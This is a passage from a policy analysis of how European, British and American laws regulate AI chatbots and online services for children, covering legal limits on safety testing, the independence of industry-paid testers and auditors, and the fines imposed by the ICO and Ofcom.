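The Act mainly concerns models that a company has placed on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. That could exclude the kind of model OpenAI shelved in September 2026.

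The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It extends the AI Office's role from models to some of the products built on them. The AI Office becomes the main supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement. It can therefore examine ChatGPT and the model behind it together. A national authority will generally still supervise a companion app that a small company builds on another company's model, but may have to ask the AI Office for help with the model.

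### Which chatbots the platform laws reach

Investigative powers are of little use if the law does not cover the product. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, September 2025) describes chatbots as in a regulatory grey zone under both the DSA and the Online Safety Act. The grey zone exists because legislators wrote these laws mainly for services where people encounter other people's content.

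The Online Safety Act can reach a chatbot in three ways:

- Users can share chatbots or their output with other users, as on Character.AI.
- The chatbot searches several websites or databases, which makes it a search service.
- It provides pornographic content, which brings a duty to keep children out.

A companion that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and produces no pornography falls outside all three. It can still encourage a teenager to depend on it or to stop eating.

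This boundary proved awkward in the case of Grok. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where people were sharing sexualised images that Grok had made. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the stand-alone Grok service because of the way the Act applies to chatbots, even though the same model could produce the same images there.

Section 100 lets Ofcom question anyone who appears to have information it needs for its online safety work, including research, even if the safety duties do not apply to them. Ofcom could therefore question the maker of a stand-alone companion, and perhaps order a test. However, it could not demand to watch the test live, and the criminal offences for ignoring or misleading Ofcom would not apply. A company that supplies the model for a chatbot inside a social network probably provides what the Act calls an "ancillary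 service", so Ofcom could demand a live view of its systems.

Parliament responded in 2026 by giving ministers the power to extend the law. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) explains that they can now make regulations under the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services for serious offences. This could bring stand-alone chatbots under Ofcom's supervision without another Act of Parliament. But the power concerns illegal content and conduct, and a chatbot can foster dependency or give poor advice about an eating disorder without breaking the criminal law.

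The DSA has a similar gap for stand-alone companions, but a chatbot built into a platform is easier to cover. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision and Ofcom's comparable powers* that the Commission opened an investigation into Snapchat's protection of minors in March 2026, and My AI is part of Snapchat.

ChatGPT comes under the DSA's strictest rules as a very large search engine. The additional duties apply from about the end of December, four months after the designation in August. OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' mental health, and the Commission will be able to inspect its systems. But Article 28 does not apply to search engines, and the designation does not cover smaller stand-alone AI companions.

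### When the test is itself a crime

Testers can lawfully check whether a chatbot offers a hotline, but to check whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material, they would have to try to make some. In Britain, creating or possessing such an image is a crime, even for a safety researcher and even if the child depicted does not exist.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says that the law prevented companies from testing for child sexual abuse material, or at least exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a repair had worked, and they had to test indirectly. A tester might check separately whether a model produces adult pornography and realistic pictures of children, then infer that it could combine the two. The inference may be wrong in either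 direction, because a filter might block the combination or a clever prompt might get past the filter.

Text can also create legal risk for testers. A new British rule, not yet in force, will extend the ban on possessing guides to abusing children to cover guides to making abuse images with AI. A tester who gets a chatbot to write one could then possess an illegal document. Tests of sexual roleplay like those jugendschutz.net ran in Germany also need careful legal advice.

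German criminal law exempts people who retrieve or possess abuse material solely for official tasks, tasks agreed with a state body, or professional duties. This exemption suits staff who examine existing images, but it is less clear whether it protects someone who prompts a model to create new ones.

Offenders use AI to generate abuse material whether or not the law exempts testers. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the British charity identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. If a rule prevents testing, developers will know less about their models' weaknesses than the offenders who exploit them.

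### Britain's scheme for authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the British government announced that it would let selected organisations carry out these tests. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. The AI Security Institute, which is helping to design the safeguards, says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that the government would authorise only a small number of organisations.

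Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) give authorised testers a legal defence. The material remains illegal, but an authorised tester does not commit an offence by producing it in an approved test. Ministers can allow tests of whether someone has built a tool for making prohibited material and of whether an ordinary model could be misused to make it. According to the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the government widened its original plan to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming.

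The Act leaves most safeguards to regulations. These can set conditions for each authorisation, allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw it, require testers to pay fees, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. An expert group is meant to work out how to stop images from leaking, protect sensitive data and look after the researchers who have to see the results. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but the government can then choose individual testers without a vote.

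That division is reasonable, because testing methods will change faster than Parliament can legislate. It also gives ministers a lot of discretion over who may examine AI models. If they authorised mainly developers, those developers would have a better way to check their own products, but outsiders would still be at legal risk.

Nobody can rely on the new defence until the regulations are made. The power to make them took effect on 29 June 2026, but none appear to exist yet. The Act's separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create abuse images had also not taken effect by August. Once it does, people who assist Ofcom in its online safety work will have a separate defence, so Ofcom could ask an outside laboratory to examine such a tool.

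Even a working authorisation scheme would remove only one obstacle to testing, the risk of prosecution. It would not give testers a right to a company's model, so the Internet Watch Foundation would still need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased one. The Foundation also objects that the scheme permits tests but does not require them, and wants a compulsory assessment before AI systems reach the market.

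A compulsory test would help most with services that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can fix them. AISI warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people download and run themselves. An offender can retrain such a model on abuse images after it has passed testing.

The EU's July 2026 reform bans AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. It also bans a system if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Proving that an outcome is reproducible normally means producing it more than once, so the ban will be easier to enforce in countries where someone may lawfully run the test.

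### Can an American state compel a risk report?

In 2022 California adopted the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, its own version of the British design code. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, challenged the Act under the First Amendment. The case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, has been twice to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours. It is a good guide to how much of the British model would survive in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

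The first appeal, in August 2024, concerned the law's version of the DPIA. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a company had to report whether the service's design could expose them to harmful or potentially harmful content, and make a plan to reduce that risk. State officials could demand the report. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were confidential. As NetChoice describes the ruling, the state was compelling companies to speak and making them its censors.

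The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* points out that the judges objected to duties that depended on the content of speech but made clear that ordinary privacy rules are often constitutional. A state can therefore more easily regulate how a company handles a child's location data than require the company to judge which articles might distress the child.

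A district court then blocked the whole law again, and the Ninth Circuit ruled on that decision on 12 March 2026. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice had not shown that the definition of covered services or the age estimation rule was unconstitutional on its face, which would require considering their full range of applications. But the court agreed that the restrictions on using children's data and the ban on manipulative design were probably too vague. The ruling did not revive the DPIA requirement.

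Both sides claimed success. NetChoice says that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, emphasises that the court lifted most of the injunction. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which supported California. Both claims can be true because the injunction covered the whole law, including parts that NetChoice did not challenge individually. The case went back to the district court, and Holland & Knight (2026) expected that the law might remain unenforced for some time.

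The vagueness ruling matters to anyone copying British standards. California had banned uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, much as the ICO's code rules out uses shown to be detrimental. British companies can ask the ICO what such a phrase means and adjust, but an American court is more likely to ask whether a company could have known in advance what the law prohibited. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could delete the vague wording and keep the substance, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid it. EPIC, a privacy group, supports such laws, but its point about drafting is sound.

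For AI, the 2024 ruling is the greater threat. A law that made developers predict whether a chatbot's lawful answers might harm teenagers would closely resemble the requirement the court blocked. A duty to report how often a model helped a tester break into a computer would be easier to defend, because it requires a measurement rather than an opinion about lawful speech. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risks, is closer to this reporting duty, though developers could still argue that it compels them to speak.

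Reports on chatbots and children could follow the same approach. A state could specify 1,000 test conversations and require the company to report how many answers named a crisis hotline and how many gave instructions for self-harm. Such a law might still face a challenge, since a chatbot's answers may count as protected speech. If the state could run the tests itself, as the AI Office can in Europe, the company would not have to write a report, but American courts would then have to consider the constitutional limits on searches and the protection of trade secrets.

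## Whether testers paid by the industry are independent

Few authorities have the staff to examine every product, so bodies that companies choose or pay do much of the testing under youth protection law. There is a reasonable case for this, since the company that profits from a product pays to have it checked, and a tester known for approving bad products should eventually lose credibility. However, a strict tester may lose customers long before a lenient one loses its reputation, because companies notice rejections at once but the public may never notice a wrong approval.

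### The JusProg dispute in Germany

JusProg is a free program that parents can install to keep children away from unsuitable websites. According to its website, the software combines the parents' settings with a central filter list and age labels in websites' code. Major German internet companies support the non-profit association that makes it. In 2022 the association's programs were the only general filters with legal approval, according to its submission on the treaty reform (JusProg, 2022).

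Filter approval matters to websites because the age labels they can use instead of other barriers count only while an approved filter can read them. One approved filter is enough, even if hardly any families have installed it.

The KJM used to decide which filters qualified, and its *Fünfter Bericht* records that it recognised two between 2011 and 2013. The recognised self-regulation bodies later took over this job, and the KJM can overturn a decision only if it exceeds the margin of discretion. JusProg applied to the FSM, which depends on funding from online companies, and these companies benefit when a filter is approved. The FSM's *Entwurf zur Fortentwicklung des Jugendmedienschutzes in Deutschland* (2023) describes the FSM's work as both advising and supervising its members.

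JusProg applied on 2 February 2019, and on 1 March the FSM told the KJM that it had approved the program. On 15 May the KJM unanimously declared the approval ineffective, with immediate effect. According to the KJM's *Beurteilung der FSM zur Eignung von „JusProg“ als Jugendschutzprogramm ist unwirksam* (2019), the program worked only on Windows PCs with the Chrome browser, while children mostly used mobile devices that could not read the age labels. Websites that had relied on the labels had to find another way to comply. Bitkom (2019) called the decision incomprehensible.

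The FSM sued on 31 May, arguing that it had examined the program properly and within the law (Medienanstalt Rheinland-Pfalz, *Factsheet JusProg Eilentscheidung*, 2019). On 28 August the Berlin Administrative Court sided with the FSM in summary proceedings and suspended the KJM's decision. The court found nothing in the treaty that required a filter to work on more than one operating system, so the FSM had stayed within its margin of discretion (Henrich, *Administrative Court suspends KJM decision on 'JusProg' youth protection system*, 2019).

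The Berlin media authority appealed, but the parties settled that part of the case on 23 December 2019. JusProg agreed to submit versions for Apple and Android devices within two months. In November 2020 the FSM approved programs for all three systems, and the KJM raised no legal objection. The KJM's *Neunter Tätigkeitsbericht der Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz*, which covers the period to February 2021, lists the main lawsuit as undecided.

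The new versions could filter websites in a browser but not the content of apps such as YouTube and Instagram, because Apple and Google did not give outside programs the access this required. In the KJM's *FSM-Eignungsprüfung von „JusProg“ ist rechtlich unbedenklich* (2021), its chair, Marc Jan Eumann, called it a paradox that a single approved filter allowed providers to distribute such content whether or not the filter could protect children inside an app.

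### What a filter test measures

The treaty requires a filter to distinguish between age groups and to recognise unsuitable content as reliably as the state of the art allows. The KJM sets the detailed criteria after consulting the recognised bodies, which must publish their assessments (Gesetze Bayern, *Anforderungen an Jugendschutzprogramme*).

Testers usually measure recognition by collecting a list of web pages, having people label each one by suitable age, and running the filter on the list. Suppose they label 1,000 pages for a 12-year-old, 400 as unsuitable and 600 as suitable. The filter wrongly passes 60 of the unsuitable pages (15%) and wrongly blocks 30 of the suitable ones (5%).

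Both rates are necessary, because a filter could block every bad page by blocking everything. The mix of pages matters too. If only 2% of the 10,000 pages a child opens are unsuitable, the same filter blocks 170 bad pages and 490 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the blocked pages are harmless, and parents may well switch the filter off.

A tester can make a filter look better by choosing easy sites to test it on. Well-known pornographic sites are easy to catch because they are probably already on the filter's blocklist. A fair test would include new pages, pages without age labels and pages in several languages, and the filter's maker would not see the test list in advance.

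These error rates don't measure how much of a child's media use a filter covers, and the FSM and the KJM disagreed about whether that mattered. The KJM wanted to know the coverage, but the court agreed with the FSM that a filter has to perform well where it runs. If a filter runs only in Chrome on a Windows PC, and a child does a fifth of their browsing there, a filter that catches 85% of unsuitable pages in that browser catches only about 17% of all the unsuitable pages the child opens. Both figures can be correct, but a website operator would naturally prefer the 85%.

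The KJM was right about children's safety, but the court had good reason to require it to follow the text of the treaty. The case is therefore weak evidence that industry money biased the FSM, and better evidence that a supervisor cannot correct a narrow test if the law defines the product's task too narrowly.

The KJM's other reviews do not settle the question either. During the same two years it checked approvals of four youth protection programs for closed systems, such as game consoles and streaming services, and found no overstepping. This means the decisions were legally defensible, which the KJM could conclude without repeating the tests, so the reviews provide little evidence of how well the programs worked. A long run of approvals is not in itself a sign of industry influence, since the KJM, a public body, gave favourable assessments to 18 age verification systems in 2020 alone.

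### Privacy programmes for children's services in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. It also lets industry groups and other organisations run "safe harbour" programmes. An organisation submits its programme's rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which invites public comments and has 180 days to decide whether to approve them. The rules must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own. The organisation must also review each member's practices every year and discipline members that break the rules.

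COPPA treats a company that follows an approved programme's rules as compliant. The company normally answers to the programme first, much as members of the FSM in Germany answer first to the FSM.

TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, ran one of these programmes. It promised the public that it checked every certified company once a year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, a figure that covers all its seals, not only those for children's services. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to give the FTC more detailed reports on its COPPA work, and it kept its safe-harbour status. In 2017 it paid another $100,000 to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it had not adequately checked popular children's websites for tracking technology.

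Skipping checks is a cruder failure than bias and is easy to prove from a company's own records, yet it went on for about seven years before the FTC acted. Customers had little reason to complain, because they got their seals with less trouble.

The FTC removed another operator, Aristotle International, from its list in August 2021. FTC staff had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members enough, and Aristotle withdrew from the programme. It was the first operator the FTC had removed, more than 20 years after Congress passed the law. The threat of removal is useful, but an authority that hardly ever removes anyone can't rely on that threat to keep testers careful.

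Amendments to the FTC's rule, which took effect in June 2025, address some of these weaknesses. Programmes must now publish a list of the services they certify and update it every six months. Their annual reports to the FTC must identify every member, include consumer complaints about members' violations, and describe disciplinary measures. The reports must also describe the programme's business model, including whether it sells members other services such as training. Every three years, each programme must report on the technology it uses to assess members.

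The disclosure about other services is the most relevant to independence. A programme that earns more from advising a company than from certifying it has an extra reason to keep that company happy. The American rule requires programmes to tell the FTC about such services but still allows them to sell them. The FSM faces a similar tension because it both advises and supervises, although advice before launch may also prevent breaches.

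### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires annual audits of very large platforms and search engines. Each company selects and pays its own auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. No firm may audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.

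*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms worked to an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. They read documents, interviewed staff, inspected settings and samples of code, and sometimes repeated a procedure themselves.

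| Platform and auditor | Protection of minors | Users' control over recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or error rate | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Accepted the age that users state | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach |
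| TikTok (KPMG) | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |

EY's treatment of age in its audit of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had the largest consequences for children. The DSA bans platforms from targeting advertising at users they know with "reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors, and EY accepted the age a user had stated as the measure of that certainty. A 12-year-old who had entered an adult's date of birth therefore counted as an adult, and the audit could not show how often this happened.

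EY's reading has some legal support, since the DSA does not require platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. But an auditor could still have estimated the error, for example by checking a sample of accounts for signs of age that Meta already held. Instead, EY used Meta's own method of identifying children as the standard for judging whether Meta had identified them correctly.

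Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok worse conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms got good conclusions on evidence that was no stronger. A platform that can hire a different firm next year has an obvious reason to prefer a confident auditor. However, KPMG was also paid by the company it audited, and it still reported unfavourably. EY also used different methods for YouTube and Meta. Vague standards could explain much of this variation without any dishonesty, because the DSA does not specify how much evidence an auditor needs.

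The researchers recommend that auditors also run algorithmic tests with automated accounts, as in the TikTok advertising study. They suggest running these accounts for up to an hour a day over 20 days, which would test what the platform does over time rather than only its settings at one moment.

Such tests are artificial and hard to replicate, and they cannot show whether a company has competent safety staff or handles complaints properly. The researchers also work at an institute that develops this method, so they have a professional interest in its adoption. They read only the public versions of the reports, and some of the missing detail may be in confidential annexes. Still, their modest conclusion that the two methods should complement each other is well supported.

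### Two American proposals for AI audits

The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, sets more detailed requirements for auditors than the DSA does. Every chatbot provider would need an independent audit each year. Auditors would have to test the chatbot's actual answers using test accounts, try to defeat its safeguards under standards set by the FTC, and measure whether the safeguards work. They could not use children's real conversations for testing.

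The bill's rule on auditors' financial ties is unusually strict and hard to apply. The provider must pay for the audit, but the auditor must not have received money or gifts from any chatbot provider in the previous three years and must promise not to receive any during the audit. Under a literal reading, the provider could pay only after the audit ended, and the payment would then bar the auditor from further audits for three years. If 100 providers each needed an audit every year, the country would need more than 300 qualified firms. EY would be ineligible at first because it recently worked for Google and Meta, which both offer chatbots.

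Congress could have providers pay into a common fund, from which the FTC would pay auditors a fixed fee. An auditor could then work every year without depending on any one provider.

The reporting rules are weaker. The provider, not the auditor, would submit the audit report to the FTC. The full report would be confidential, and the public would see a redacted summary from the provider and a short one from the FTC. Researchers could apply for anonymised data but would have to agree not to re-identify any provider, so they could not tell parents which chatbot had failed. The FTC could accept a comparable audit under foreign law. If it accepted a DSA audit as weak as some in the first round, that would undo much of the bill's testing requirement.

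Under one clause, passing an audit would not protect a provider from liability under other laws, which would reduce the damage from a lenient audit. By contrast, a COPPA safe harbour or an FSM decision gives a company considerable legal protection.

In California, OpenAI helped promote rules for audits that it would itself be subject to. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had planned competing ballot measures on children and chatbots. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans. On 9 January 2026, the two organizations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require independent safety audits. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* describes the audits as annual.

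Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure and called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that companies would submit the audits to the state's attorney general, who would enforce the law. Common Sense Media's original version would also have let individuals sue, but the joint version dropped this provision. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety and technology groups complained that the measure would shield companies from accountability.

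OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told KQED that the company's partner, Common Sense Media, had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate". A tester's reputation is valuable to the company it tests, and a tester that lets a partner benefit from its reputation may find it awkward to criticise that partner. Even so, Common Sense Media published its unfavourable test of ChatGPT for Teens later that year and stood by it when OpenAI objected.

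### Who selects, pays, instructs and dismisses the tester

| Scheme | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who decides what to test | Who can drop the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German filter approval | The filter's maker, from the recognised bodies | The industry that funds the body | The KJM sets criteria after consulting the bodies | The maker can go to another body; the KJM can withdraw recognition |
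| COPPA safe harbour | The company | The company | The programme, under rules the FTC has approved | The company can leave; the FTC can withdraw approval |
| DSA audit | The platform | The platform | The auditor, within general EU rules | The platform can hire another firm |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Apparently the provider, since the audit section names nobody else | The provider | The FTC | Apparently the provider, as no rule prevents a change |

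All four schemes use industry money and let the company choose its tester. The choice of tester is probably the greater threat to independence, because a tester who is sure of getting the work has less to fear from delivering bad news. In Britain, the company pays for Ofcom's expert reports, but Ofcom appoints or approves the expert. Germany's USK committees also receive industry support, but a state representative has to sign each rating.

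Supervisors also need secure funding. A regulator that could not pay for its own tests would have to trust the industry's results, even if it were legally independent. Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin notes that the broadcasting fee German households pay covers the additional cost of supervision under the reformed treaty.

The best evidence for not letting companies choose the testers they pay comes from outside youth protection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.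 These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and their factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which one mattered most. A chatbot's behavior is also harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But the reform was cheap and still used private auditors, so it would be reasonable to start with the same package for AI: assignment by the regulator, a fixed fee from a common fund, and repeat tests.

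### Re-testing approved products

Nobody has published the equivalent figures for youth protection, which would show how often an approved product fails when someone else tests it. A regulator could find out fairly easily by giving a random sample of approved products to a second team that does not know who approved them or what the first testers found. The regulator should also include some rejected products, so that the second team cannot assume that every product passed.

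Products change after approval, so the second team should test the approved version if it still exists, and the current version separately. It should compare products whose testers the company chose with similar products whose testers the regulator assigned. If 25% of approvals in the first group and 10% in the second failed the repeat test, testing about 100 products in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

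Germany has too few approved filters for such a study. The American safe harbours are a better place to start, because the 2025 amendments require programmes to publish the names of certified services. Researchers can now sample services from those lists and check them for forbidden tracking without needing permission. For chatbots, the best opportunity would be the first audits under any new law, if the regulator assigns some of the auditors at random.

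## Whether sanctions change products, including those of companies abroad

A test result protects children only if the company then fixes its product or an authority keeps children from using it. The British cases suggest that companies often change or withdraw a service before they are fined. Small sites abroad have mostly not paid Ofcom's fines, and German media authorities have been trying since 2020 to make pornography sites based in Cyprus check their visitors' ages.

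### How large a fine has to be

The case for fines is that companies compare the cost of obeying the law with the cost of breaking it. Suppose a company saves £2 million a year for four years by not checking ages. If the regulator catches one such company in five, the fine has to exceed £40 million to make breaking the law unprofitable. Doubling the chance of detection would halve that figure. The calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, which may matter more than the fine to a well-known company.

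The table shows the maximum fine under each law for a company with annual revenue of €10 billion. Where a law sets both a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue, the higher normally applies.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| German treaty (JMStV) | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| British data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €400 million |
| Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Up to €1 billion |
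| Digital Services Act (DSA) | 6% of worldwide turnover | €600 million |
| AI Act, duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €300 million |
| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €700 million |

The company would earn the maximum German fine in less than half an hour. The German authorities therefore depend on their power to ban or block a service when they act against a large foreign platform. The other maximum fines are high enough to matter to almost any company, but regulators rarely impose fines close to them.

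### The first fine under the British children's code

The ICO imposed its first fine under its design code on 4 February 2026, almost four and a half years after the deadline for companies to comply. 5Rights Foundation's *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children’s Code* welcomed the fine as "long overdue".

The ICO fined MediaLab, the American owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) shows that most of the delay in imposing the fine came before the investigation began. The ICO had identified social media as a high-risk sector in May 2021, and Imgur came to its attention as the eleventh most popular place for British children to watch videos online. It wrote to MediaLab in August 2024, opened an investigation that December, and imposed the fine less than 14 months later.

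Imgur's terms allowed children under 13 to use the site if a parent supervised them. But MediaLab, Imgur's owner, did not check anyone's age or ask any parent for consent, so it had no legal basis for using these children's data. It had also never written a data protection impact assessment on the risks to children. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) estimated that about 96,000 British children under 13 used Imgur in 2023.

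The ICO calculated the fine in five steps:

1. It took the legal maximum for each breach, which was £17.5 million for using the data unlawfully and £8.7 million for the missing DPIA.
2. It rated both breaches as of medium seriousness and took 15% of each maximum.
3. It multiplied the results by 7% to reflect MediaLab's size, which gave £183,750 and £91,350, or £275,100 together.
4. It considered aggravating and mitigating factors and made no change.
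5. It took off 10% because MediaLab had accepted the findings, had blocked British users, and had promised to fix the problems before letting them back.

The ICO had proposed £393,000, which is exactly what the same formula gives with 10% instead of 7% in the third step. Between the proposal and the final fine, MediaLab sent newer financial figures. The published notice blacks out the company's turnover, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fine was a significant burden.

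In May 2025 MediaLab, which owns Imgur, told the ICO that it was considering age checks and expected to finish a DPIA by the autumn. In August it dropped the idea of age checks, citing the cost and its planned exit from Britain, and said it did not expect to finish the DPIA before leaving. It blocked British users from Imgur on 30 September. Children in Britain can no longer easily see harmful images on the site, but British adults have lost access too, and the block does not protect children in other countries.

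ICO's *Statement update on Imgur investigation* (2025) states that a company remains responsible for earlier breaches after it leaves the country. Even so, leaving helped MediaLab get its 10% reduction. The reduction is defensible because a company that has stopped breaking the law needs less deterring, but it rewards companies for leaving as much as for fixing their products.

### The Reddit fine

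Later that month the ICO fined the discussion site Reddit £14,472,500, a far larger sum (ICO, *Reddit, Inc*, 2026). Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but it had no way of checking ages until July 2025. It also had no data protection impact assessment of the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed teenagers to use the site.

Reddit argued, in part, that it needed younger children's data to perform a contract with them. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the ICO replied that Reddit did not offer its service to under-13s, so there was no offer for them to accept. The ICO also held that moderation is no substitute for these duties, because harmful posts stay visible until a moderator removes them. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot company that bans young children in its terms but relies on filters to protect those who get in.

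MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026) reports that the fine would have been £17.6 million if Reddit's arguments had not led the ICO to revise parts of its assessment. The final £14.5 million (nearly $19 million) was about 1.4% of Reddit's 2024 revenue of about $1.3 billion and 0.9% of its 2025 revenue of about $2.2 billion. It equaled roughly three days' revenue in 2025. The ceiling for a company of that size is 4% of turnover rather than £17.5 million, so the fine was between a fifth and a little over a third of the maximum, depending on which year's revenue is used.

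Reddit appealed on 1 April 2026, and the tribunal had listed a hearing for March 2027. On 4 December, the ICO announced that the appeal had ended (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Reddit must now pay the £14.47m fine in full. The company said in a statement that it still disagreed with the decision but was "putting this matter behind us" (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*).

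Reddit made its main product changes in July 2025, seven months before the fine, when it began verifying ages for mature content and asking new users to declare their age. The ICO had sent its provisional findings on 8 July, but the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect on 25 July, so the timing does not show which regulator prompted the changes. The ICO told Reddit that children can easily get around self-declaration, and is keeping the new checks under review (ICO, 2026).

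The ICO has good reason to doubt self-declared ages. Addleshaw Goddard describes an international review in which privacy authorities examined almost 900 websites and apps used by children. The examiners could get past the age checks on 72% of them, most often where the service only asked for the user's age. A regulator that counted every new age question as an improvement would therefore greatly overstate its success.

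### Three years of appeals by TikTok

The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 (ICO, 2025), before it fined either of these companies, but for breaches that took place before companies had to follow the code. The breach was similar to Reddit's. TikTok's rules excluded children under 13, yet it processed the data of more than 1.4 million of them in Britain, according to Harris-Davison (2026).

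TikTok first argued that the ICO had no power to issue the fine. A tribunal rejected that argument in July 2025, and TikTok lost a further appeal in August 2026. It then dropped its challenge and agreed to pay, as The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026) reports. This was almost three and a half years after the fine and more than six years after the period it covered.

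The sum was also small for TikTok, which settled another children's privacy case in August 2026 for £293 million, about 23 times as much, according to the Irish Examiner's *TikTok reaches £293m settlement over alleged breach of children’s privacy* (2026).

TikTok and Reddit eventually agreed to pay, which many of Ofcom's targets have not done. Large companies have staff, advertisers and often property in Britain, so they cannot easily ignore a debt there.

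### Ofcom's unpaid fines

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. These figures come from a letter to Parliament by Ofcom's head of online safety (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

Most of the 11 are small services based overseas. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) counts nine companies that are outside Britain or do not say where they are, whose fines came to £6.1 million by the end of June. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the owners, who may have registered the company in a place that requires little information about them, and then persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment.

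American courts may well refuse to enforce Ofcom's fines. 4chan, an American message board, sued Ofcom in Washington after Ofcom tried to enforce the Act against it. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the court as noting that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where the site could rely on the protection of American courts. Byrne represents 4chan, and the title overstates what Ofcom admitted. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Two bills in Congress would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

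Sites may change even when they have not paid their fines. According to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Dawes said that four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British visitors and three were running exactly as before. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and announced at the same time that the site had introduced age checks. The money Ofcom collects is not the only measure of its success, but three unchanged sites out of 11 is a poor result for services that it chose because of the risks they posed.

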